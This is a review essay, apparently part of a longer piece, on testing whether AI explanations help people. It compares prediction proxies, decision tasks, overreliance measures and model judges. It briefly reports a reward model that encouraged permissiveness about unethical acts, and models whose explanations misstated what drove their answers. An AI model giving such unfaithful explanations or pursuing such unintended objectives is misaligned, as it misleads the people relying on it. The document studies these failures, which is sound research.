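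The researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees and assigned 80 to each of three conditions. One group saw only 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by how certain the classifier was of each species. Another saw counterfactuals, in which an animal changed gradually until the classifier's output flipped. The third saw concept-based explanations, which highlight regions of several pictures that correspond to a pattern inside the network. Participants marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant and wrote a reason. The table shows the percentage who were right.

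| Attribute | Simple display | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Color (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The simple display beat the concept-based explanations by almost 49 points, and the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the simple display. People who saw concepts did worse than guessing, so the explanations must have misled them. About 81% thought the background was relevant. Their written reasons suggest this happened because many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlights often covered the whole animal, and nobody could tell from them whether its color or shape mattered.

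The written reasons also helped to explain the mistakes people made with counterfactuals. In these pictures, the background changed very slightly along with the animal. Twenty-one people mentioned this, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. Across all three groups, people often missed the color clue if they expected it to separate the two species perfectly. Those who thought in terms of likelihood coped better with exceptions. The researchers could not have learned how to improve the explanations from the percentages alone.

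Two coders read the reasons and excluded 48 participants who had copied their answers or seriously misunderstood the task. They removed 21 people from the concept group, 18 from the counterfactual group and nine from the group with the simple display. Removing more of the confused participants should have raised the concept group's score, so its poor result is convincing. The counterfactual group's lead of less than four points might shrink or disappear if everyone were included.

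Sorting attributes into relevant and irrelevant also oversimplifies what the classifier does. Bending the animal, which is part of its posture, flipped the output for 3.6% of pictures, almost as many as changing the blocks' shape. A participant who called posture relevant was partly right but got no credit. Three of the five attributes were relevant, so anyone who marked all five relevant would have scored 60%.

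Sixt and colleagues prefer this task to prediction because lay people can do it without understanding the whole model. In pilot studies, they also asked people whether a model was fit to use, but participants approved models they knew were biased. A researcher who recorded only the approval would have wrongly concluded that participants hadn't noticed the bias.

### Picking the true description of a training objective

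Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores responses and may reward behavior nobody intended. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) built a system designed to state in plain words what such training encourages. In one run on a reward model meant to make responses more helpful, the system listed longer responses and more "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" among the behaviors encouraged. A developer would want to be able to report that before releasing the model.

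The system illustrates each objective with responses from successive stages of training. In a user study, participants looked at such examples and picked which of four objectives the examples illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time when the system had chosen the examples and 25.5% of the time when they were chosen at random. Guessing would give 25%.

The selected examples clearly helped, but not much. If participants either know the answer or guess among all four options, the share who know it is (0.399 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 20%. The score of 0.399 depends on how similar the false options are to the true one, so researchers can't compare it directly with scores from other studies.

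This test shows whether examples can convey a description to a person, but not whether the description is true of the training. The researchers checked that separately, partly by running the system on rewards they had built from three objectives of their own.

### Knowing more than one can say

People can often do things they can't describe. A moderator who has used the classifier for a year may sense which reviews it will flag without being able to say why. She would get no credit for that ability on a test that asked her to describe the model. The 11 accurate predictors in Baer and colleagues' study may have been in the same position. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that an abstract pattern in a line graph is hard to put into words, and treat the descriptions as a secondary measure.

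Philosophers disagree about whether such a moderator understands the classifier. Sullivan argues that the abilities that make up understanding are like those involved in knowing facts, not practical skills. On that view, the moderator's sense of what the classifier will do might not count as understanding. But a researcher doesn't have to settle this. If users have to report what a model relies on, knowledge they can't express doesn't help them do it. If they only have to notice bad flags, it matters little that they can't describe the rule, and a test of description would underrate an explanation that helped them.

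Researchers can also check whether participants who describe the model wrongly still understand some of how it works. They could follow the free-text question with a list of options, since someone who has learned the pattern may recognize it in another person's words. Baer and colleagues suggest interviews, or asking participants to think aloud as they predict. Researchers could also use test items on which a cue and the real rule give different answers, as in a careful prediction test. For example, someone who writes that the AI looks for rising lines but correctly labels a peak on a falling line knows more than they wrote.

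People can also give a correct description without understanding it. Baer and colleagues note that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct, which may be why some people named the pattern and still predicted badly. In other cases, the explanation itself can supply the words for a correct description. A list of cue words like the one in Arora and colleagues' experiment would do this.

A good question is therefore about something the explanation doesn't state. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that, with the kinds of explanation they found easiest to understand, people grasped what the explanation stated but did poorly on what it left unspecified. At the booking site, a researcher who has shown moderators highlights of the word "husband" could ask what the classifier does when a review mentions both a husband and a cramped bathroom.

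## The case for testing the decisions people make with explanations

The booking site pays its moderators to remove fake reviews and leave honest ones alone. If highlights help them do that, it matters little whether the moderators can predict the classifier's output or describe its rule. Moderators who score well on a prediction test can still remove honest reviews if the highlights don't help them decide which ones are fake.

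In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) apply this argument to explanations in general, treating an explanation as information that has value only if it improves somebody's decisions. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman complains that many researchers test whether people understand an explanation or find it intuitive without saying what anyone would use it for. When researchers do measure decisions, explanations often make little difference. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve the quality of the decisions, a result that ratings and prediction tests could not have revealed.

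### What to measure

Researchers who run a decision task compare the accuracy of the person alone, the model alone, and the two together. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, use the term complementary performance for a pair that beats both the person and the model. It is a demanding standard, but a pair that does worse than the model alone raises the question of why the person is involved at all. (There may be a good legal or moral reason.)

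Overall accuracy doesn't show how people used the advice, so researchers also record how often participants accept it when it is right and when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, so:

accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

Here *p* is the share of the model's advice that is right, *r* is the share of right advice that people accept, and *w* is the share of wrong advice that they accept.

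Suppose the moderators decide on 100 reviews, and the classifier is right about 75 of them.

| | Classifier's output only | Output and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 75 (80%) | 66 of 75 (88%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 25 (40%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 15 = 75 | 66 + 9 = 75 |

With the highlights, the moderators make six more correct decisions where the classifier is right and six fewer where it is wrong. Their accuracy stays at 75%, but they now accept most of the classifier's mistakes.

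The same change in behavior would look like an improvement with a better classifier. If the classifier were right about 90 of the 100 reviews, the acceptance rates in the table would raise accuracy from 78% to 83%. If it were right about only 50, the same rates would lower accuracy from 70% to 62%. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that an explanation helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

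When a question has more than two possible answers, people can reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures error recovery, which is how often participants reject wrong advice and choose the right answer.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to calling reliance inappropriate whenever the advice turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999%, an unsure person should follow the model, even on the rare occasion when it errs. Fok and Weld propose judging people by whether they relied on whichever was more likely to be right. This is fairer to the individual, but acceptance rates are still useful for comparing explanations, because bad luck should affect every group about equally.

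### The same explanations in two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether a proxy task leads to the same conclusions as the decision it stands in for. Their two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and the same question, whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time.

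For half of the meals, the AI's explanation was four example photographs of meals it had classed as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognized. Either kind of explanation could reveal a mistake. The examples might show that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a list might include avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

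In the proxy task, 183 crowd workers saw the explanation and predicted the AI's answer. They also saw the meal's true fat content, so the task wouldn't test their knowledge of nutrition. In the decision task, 102 crowd workers gave their own answers. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
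|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Participants who preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred this version | 37% | 63% |

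Preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the decision task, people trusted and preferred the AI with ingredient lists, but were 15 points less accurate with the lists when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two explanations, because the AI was wrong about only a quarter of the meals. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

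Explanations improved decisions on average. Participants who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations and 46% for those who had no help. But people with explanations did no better than the AI alone.

Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal happened because people avoid mental effort when they can. In the proxy task, participants had to study the explanations, and they rated the lists as slightly more demanding. In the decision task, they could skip a demanding list and accept the recommendation. Participants may also have thought that an AI with harder explanations was more competent. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask participants about mental demand in the decision task.

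Buçinca and colleagues also watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. These participants behaved more like those in the proxy task. Eight preferred the examples, and ten found them easier to understand. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people think harder about them. If so, having people think aloud, a common way to study how they use explanations, also changes how they use them. However, these participants may have differed from the crowd workers in other ways. They also tended to agree with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, the opposite of the online result.

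The experiments are good evidence against relying on preferences, but weaker evidence against prediction tests. The prediction scores were equal, so they didn't reveal a difference that mattered when people made decisions, but they didn't favor the wrong explanation either. The preferences in the proxy task even favored the examples, which later helped people catch more errors. A designer would have chosen the wrong explanation by following the preferences from the decision task.

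The prediction test was also poor. Participants knew the true fat content, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always predicted the true answer would have scored about 75%. The average participant scored 64%. Hase and Bansal had avoided this problem by choosing equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, and a test like theirs might have distinguished between the two explanations.

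### When people and the model are equally good

In most earlier decision studies, the model was much better than the participants. Bansal and colleagues cite a study of deceptive hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and the two together 75%. Explanations can raise accuracy in such a study just by leading people to accept more of the model's advice.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The models, now long out of date, got about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 in each group passed the screening and finished. On the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus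 for accuracy above 90%, which they couldn't reach by always following the model.

One group worked alone, and another saw the model's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions. Some explanations supported only the model's answer, and others also supported its second choice. An adaptive version included support for the second choice only when the model's confidence was low.

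People working with the model beat both the model and unassisted people on all three tasks, but explanations didn't significantly increase this advantage. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the answer.

The flat average hid opposite effects, as in the moderators' example. Explaining only the model's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right. When the model was wrong, these explanations lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and LSAT questions but raised it by 5 points on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves.

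Even phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand did not significantly improve accuracy, though people liked them. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked adaptive explanations said the AI's assistance helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

The control condition matters because if Bansal and colleagues had compared explanations with a bare answer, they might have credited the explanations with a benefit that people could get from a single percentage. Their results may not apply to experts, and participants always saw the advice before deciding, which may have discouraged them from thinking independently.

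### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld, who also worked on that study, argue that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the answer. In their main example, an AI draws a path through a maze, and a person can check the path much faster than they could solve the maze.

Most explanations don't let people check whether a model's answer is right. Suppose a movie review praises the special effects and then calls the film terrible. A model that labels the review positive can highlight the praise, and the highlights will look reasonable even though the label is wrong. On a hotel booking site, highlighting the word "husband" doesn't show that a review is fake. A record that the writer never stayed at the hotel would be much more useful.

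For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verification more important than faithfulness. For example, a valid path through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, regardless of how the AI found the path.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Twenty-one of the other 24 didn't. The remaining three did, but the advice might have been enough without the explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Bansal and colleagues had also listed one of the five successes, a trivia study, among those without complementary performance.

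*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study of language models that offers some support for testing decisions. Explanations increased people's reliance on a model's answers, while links to sources helped them reject wrong ones.

Cohen and colleagues found that a newer model's explanations can improve people's use of both right and wrong advice. They gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions, six of which ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly. Each group of 20 saw different information:

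| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The expert explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues. Only the students who saw the model's own explanations beat the model's 60% accuracy, possibly because readers can check a written argument against the wording of a logic question.

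The groups were small, and no group worked without the AI, so the study can't establish that students and the AI do better together than either does alone. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, so one may be a mistake. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

The benefit didn't extend to visual puzzles. In another experiment, 27 students solved pattern puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw an AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence increased. This experiment used different models from the LSAT study, so it isn't clear whether the type of task or the quality of the explanations made the difference.

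### Persuasive explanations

A language model can also write a fluent case for a wrong answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a class. Participants all saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

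Accuracy didn't change significantly as explanations became more persuasive, though the researchers had expected it to fall. Neutral explanations led people to follow the AI more often than predictions alone did. Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive slowed decisions and had no clear effect on reliance, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

In an exploratory analysis, when participants saw explanations, their acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as their acceptance of right ones, which may help explain why greater reliance didn't improve accuracy. About 30% of participants who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive groups, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

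The results fit Fok and Weld's argument. A person's education and marital status make a high income more or less likely but can't prove it, so even a well-written explanation gives the reader little to check. The results also show that explanations can increase overreliance without being manipulative.

### Decisions about the model itself

Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about single cases and suggest that explanations may be more useful for debugging or auditing a model. Researchers can test these uses with decisions too. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an early version of such a test, in which people choose between two models that perform about equally well in validation, one of which has a known bug.

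In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave 43 people with machine-learning experience a similar choice. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on mislabeled images, so it responded to cars. After studying 32 examples, participants judged which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's output.

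Some participants saw heat maps from one of two standard methods, either during training only or throughout. Others saw an "oracle" heat map, which the researchers designed to point to the right answer. No explanation significantly improved performance on either task. When choosing between models, people without heat maps were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for those who saw the oracle throughout. With only about six people in each group, the study could have missed a large benefit.

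Im and colleagues say that explanations nonetheless helped people describe the models more accurately, but their data are mixed. Five of the 12 people who saw the oracle mentioned that one model reacted to cars or other vehicles, compared with one of the six who saw no heat maps. But in the blurring task, five of the six people without heat maps noticed that blurring didn't change the output when the model had found no bus or train. Only three of the 24 who saw standard heat maps noticed this, so the maps may have distracted them from a simple pattern.

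### How much an explanation could help

When explanations don't improve decisions, either the explanations are poor or the task leaves them little room to help. Guo and colleagues propose calculating how much explanations could improve decisions before running the full study.

They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with each outcome and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. If this decision-maker sees information *V*, the expected score is:

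R(*V*) = E[ maxₐ E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* ) ]

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the true state, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the score for taking that action in that state. The outer E averages over the cases. The score can penalize some mistakes more than others. For example, the booking site could set a larger penalty for removing an honest review than for missing a fake one. With no information about the individual case, the best possible score is R(∅).

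Guo and colleagues then define three values:

- **Theoretic value** is R(*X*) − R(∅), where *X* is all the information in the case. It is the most that anyone could gain by using that information perfectly.
- **Human-complementary value** is R(*X*) − R(*A*ᴴ), where *A*ᴴ is the decision a person makes without the explanation. It measures the useful information that people's decisions don't yet reflect.
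- **Behavioral value** is *B* − *B*₀, where *B* is people's average score with the explanation and *B*₀ is their average score without it.

Suppose half of the booking site's reviews are fake and each correct decision earns one point. Someone who never reads the reviews can average 0.50. If an ideal reader could average 0.90, the theoretic value is 0.40. If the moderators average 0.70 without highlights, the human-complementary value is 0.20. Highlights that raise the moderators' average to 0.74 have a behavioral value of 0.04, a fifth of the available improvement.

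The theoretic value is the same for every explanation. An explanation computed from the input and the model's output contains nothing new for an ideal reader, who has already extracted everything useful from the input. It can help only people who have missed something. Guo and colleagues therefore reject the claim that explanations must let people verify the answer, since an explanation can also help by drawing attention to information a person would otherwise overlook.

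They used the method to reanalyze the beer and book review experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already contained, so the method would have predicted the disappointing result. In a study of deceptive hotel reviews, where people had more to gain, highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). But random highlights raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so much of the benefit may not have depended on what the real highlights showed.

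The method has practical limits. Researchers need the correct answers and an agreed way to score decisions. With images or long texts, they must also group similar cases before estimating the ideal score, and the estimate depends on the grouping. In two of their demonstrations, Guo and colleagues generated the "human" decisions with a rule or a language model, so it is not yet clear how well the method predicts the results of new studies.

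### In defense of proxy tasks

Decision tasks take a lot of time and effort. Buçinca and colleagues concede that requiring them could slow the field down, and they call for less demanding tests that predict the results of realistic ones. Marusich and colleagues note that newer models had appeared by the time they finished collecting data. Overreliance is especially hard to measure when a model is good. If the model is right 95% of the time, a participant who decides on 20 typical cases will see only one mistake on average.

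Decision scores also depend on how much participants trust the model and how skilled they are, as well as on how well they understand it. In the hotel review study, random highlights improved the scores. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students adopted the AI's conflicting answer 82% of the time when they had little confidence in their own, but 36% of the time when they were very confident. If decisions don't improve, a prediction test can help show whether people failed to understand the model or understood it and couldn't use what they knew.

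A decision study may reveal little beyond its own application, which defenders of proxies can also cite as an objection. Explanations helped with logic questions but not with visual puzzles, and results differed even between beer and book reviews when the model was wrong. But prediction tests have the same problem. In the nutrition experiments, one could not tell from the prediction scores how well people would catch errors about the same meals.

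Many decision tasks are themselves proxies for real decisions. The crowd workers in the nutrition experiment earned a flat $5 and did not have to eat the meals. People with more at stake might study explanations that these workers skipped.

Finally, researchers can score a decision only if they know what counts as a good one. A reader of Hullman's post imagines an AI that advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. The AI explains that the department mistreats women, and the student enrolls out of indignation. The explanation made her decision worse by the AI's measure, which is regret, but she may also care about other things. Hullman agrees that a fuller account of explanations should cover cases like this, where the researchers' score leaves out something the person values.

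## The case for letting language models stand in for participants

Many human studies of explanations, including Hase and Bansal's, are too small to detect the effects they test for. Larger studies cost more and take longer.

A model judge is a language model that takes the participant's place. Unlike a person, it can answer many thousands of prediction questions without getting tired, and researchers can start it afresh for each one so that it doesn't improve with practice.

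Collecting more answers from a language model judge gives a more precise estimate of that judge's performance only. Any competent reader can be used to test whether an explanation contains any information about the model's behavior. But to learn whether explanations would help the booking site's moderators predict the classifier's outputs, researchers need evidence that explanations help judges and moderators to a similar extent.

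### From human readers to GPT-4

The method comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which used counterfactual simulation to test written explanations. In one example, GPT-4 said that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was reasonable, but it would mislead a reader into expecting GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, when GPT-4 said it wasn't.

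The researchers had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Readers then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it didn't. They calculated two scores from the rest:

precision = share of the implied answers that the model actually gives

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions

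An explanation scores higher for generality if it covers a wider variety of questions. "Humans do not consume meat" has implications for Christians, Americans and children, while "Muslims do not consume pork" covers a much narrower range.

Having people judge explanations takes a lot of work. Three people judged each question, so one explanation could require 30 judgments, and every reader first had to pass an 11-question exam. The researchers therefore checked whether a model could replace the human readers. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

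| Task | Between people | People and GPT-4 | People and GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions that require several facts | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| Which of two replies to a post a model would prefer | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers kept human readers for the yes-or-no questions and used GPT-4 for the preference task. People agreed least on that task, so a judge could match their level of agreement without answering much like any of them. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's answers were less noisy, which is possible, but a kappa of 0.296 still leaves a lot of disagreement.

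The readers were also unusual because they had learned a strict rule for when to answer and could use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. A model can probably imitate people who follow a rule more easily than it can imitate users who guess however they like.

Precision on the yes-or-no questions was between 77% and 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The version published in 2024 also reports that explanations written by people were far more precise. Precision barely correlated with people's plausibility ratings (0.012), although those ratings correlated with one another (0.388). Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make them more precise.

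The study had no condition without explanations, so its precision scores don't reveal how much the explanations helped.

### How much an explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that condition and used models for every prediction. Their test has four steps:

1. A model decides a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
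2. The researchers find another case in the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer. It predicts the answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model decides the new case, and the researchers check the predictions.

They report the result as the Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

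NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the most that accuracy could have risen. For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. They gained 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 34.7%, which means the explanations removed about a third of the errors. An NSG of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative one means they made predictions worse.

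Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results of five predictors. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's gain was 8.9 to 10.3 points, far narrower than any in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

Every model's explanations improved predictions overall, with NSGs from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average NSG was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest for diabetes, at 42.8%. On the moral dilemmas, explanations by Google's Gemma 3 models made predictions worse.

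Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. They list the rate of such explanations for ten models, and it ranges from 6% to 15%. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. These rates probably overstate the harm, because they include cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway.

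Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's own explanation is better than another model's. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The NSG fell in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The small drop also means that most of the benefit came from reasons another capable model could have supplied, perhaps because models handle such cases in similar ways. That makes a high NSG weaker evidence of faithfulness than the paper's title suggests.

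The result also depends on the predictor. The three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points from explanations, while the two stronger ones gained about 5. Normalizing the scores narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The same formula gives an NSG of 33% to 36% for the weaker predictors and about 24% for the stronger ones.

Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. When the first model gave the same answer to both cases, predictors without explanations expected a different answer 17% to 39% of the time. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. People may not have this tendency, in which case they have less to gain. In the experiment by Hong and Roth, people often assumed that the model would repeat its first answer. Mayne and colleagues had no human participants, so their results don't show how much these explanations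 would help a person.

### Explaining behavior nobody planned to test

In both of these studies, researchers chose the kind of question in advance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHIVE that instead searches for behavior worth explaining. The researchers developed it in a program run by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. CHIVE runs a model on a set of prompts and collects 30 responses to each. A second model reads the responses and flags anything unexpected. An agent then tries to find the cause by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measuring how often the behavior still occurs after each one. Another model scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

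In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, and the proposed explanation was that a function's parameter names had caused it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. CHIVE can test this by renaming them and counting the errors in 30 new responses.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the prompt edits as correct answers. They don't treat the written explanations as true, since a model wrote them and many probably omit something or are partly wrong. This is a sensible safeguard, because the measured effects stay the same however convincing a judge finds an explanation.

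They used these answers to test tools that read a model's internal activity and describe it, often in words. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some predictors could also use one of three such tools. None of the tools improved predictions over those made from the transcript alone. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never linked them as cause and effect.

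This result is informative because one group saw only the transcript. In the Gemma case, a tool reported that the model was "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the misleading names. In other cases the output was irrelevant or misleading, and the gains and losses canceled out, so the Gemma case alone would make the tool look more successful than it was.

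Karvonen and colleagues warn that their test is only a proxy for how auditors use these tools. Most of the behaviors were simple. Anyone who can run the model could try the edit instead of predicting its effect, but auditors often use these tools when they can't check the answer. The predictor was also a strong model that could read a long transcript closely. A person who can't do that might get more from a tool's summary, or might find the summary confusing.

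Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's measured edits to train two Qwen models to predict how edits would change the models' own behavior. Both models also got better at predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answer, a task that wasn't in the training data.

### Whether judges predict as people do

Hong and Roth made the most direct comparison of model judges and people by giving both the same kind of test. The judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, predicted how three older models would answer altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. Chains of thought and post hoc explanations helped about equally.

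The 28 people improved by only 2 points, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700. The table compares them with GPT-4.1 for each way of altering the questions. Its figures are for GPT-4's chains of thought, while the people saw both kinds of explanation on a smaller set of questions.

| How the question changed | People: without → with | GPT-4.1: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a related question | 56% → 54% | 49% → 69% |
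| GPT-4 wrote a related question | 46% → 47% | 66% → 81% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a related question | 58% → 58% | 60% → 78% |
| An "if" clause changed an assumption | 36% → 40% | 53% → 72% |
| Added facts gave more context | 76% → 82% | 82% → 83% |
| A related term replaced the key term | 76% → 80% | 35% → 50% |
| A word such as "all" became "some" | 82% → 84% | 33% → 56% |

According to the abstract, self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". The human results weren't consistent, since accuracy fell for one type of question, stayed the same for another and rose by 1 to 6 points for the rest. Explanations helped people most on questions with added facts, where they helped GPT-4.1 least. With only 100 answers per type, the differences among the human gains could be due to chance, but they are no evidence that LLM judges can identify the questions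 on which explanations help people.

Even the 2-point gain may have come from practice rather than the explanations, because participants always answered without explanations first, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. They were also volunteer students, most of whom used language models often, so other people might have done better or worse.

Much of the difference between judges and people comes from different rules. People had to choose yes or no, while judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. On the questions where "all" became "some", explanations raised the share GPT-4.1 attempted from 39% to 66%, but raised its accuracy on those it attempted only from 84% to 85%.

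If GPT-4.1 had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy on these questions would have risen from about 63% to 73%, a gain of 10 points instead of 23. It might have gained less if, like many participants, it had guessed that the model would repeat its first answer. A fair comparison would have required judges to answer every question or allowed people to decline.

The judges' averages may also contain errors. In a few rows of the detailed results, a judge's overall accuracy is higher than the share of questions it attempted, which is impossible if every declined question counts as wrong.

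The judges' individual predictions didn't match people's closely either. The two agreed 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, compared with 50% for random guessing. These figures match the weaker judge's breakdown by question type. The stronger judge's breakdown averages about 57% in both phases, so the better predictor was no better as a substitute for a person. Agreement didn't rise when judges and people had read the same explanation, which suggests that they used it differently.

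These results seem to conflict with *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, where GPT-4 agreed closely with people, but that study's participants had passed an exam on when an explanation implies an answer. Hong and Roth's participants got guidelines and examples but could guess in their own way, which is closer to what a user would do.

The judges also gave no confidence ratings. A study that used only judges would have reported a large gain in accuracy and missed the sharp rise in people's confidence.

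### When judges rate explanations highly

Researchers also ask judges to rate explanations, which is easier still because nobody has to write prediction questions. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) compared such ratings with what people learned. They wanted to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that splits the possible faults most evenly.

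A program learned this strategy from examples, and a chain of language models turned it into written explanations. Three judges scored the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and generally preferred them to explanations that a single model wrote directly. In two other tasks, the judges also preferred the chain's explanations to hand-written templates that had successfully taught people in earlier studies.

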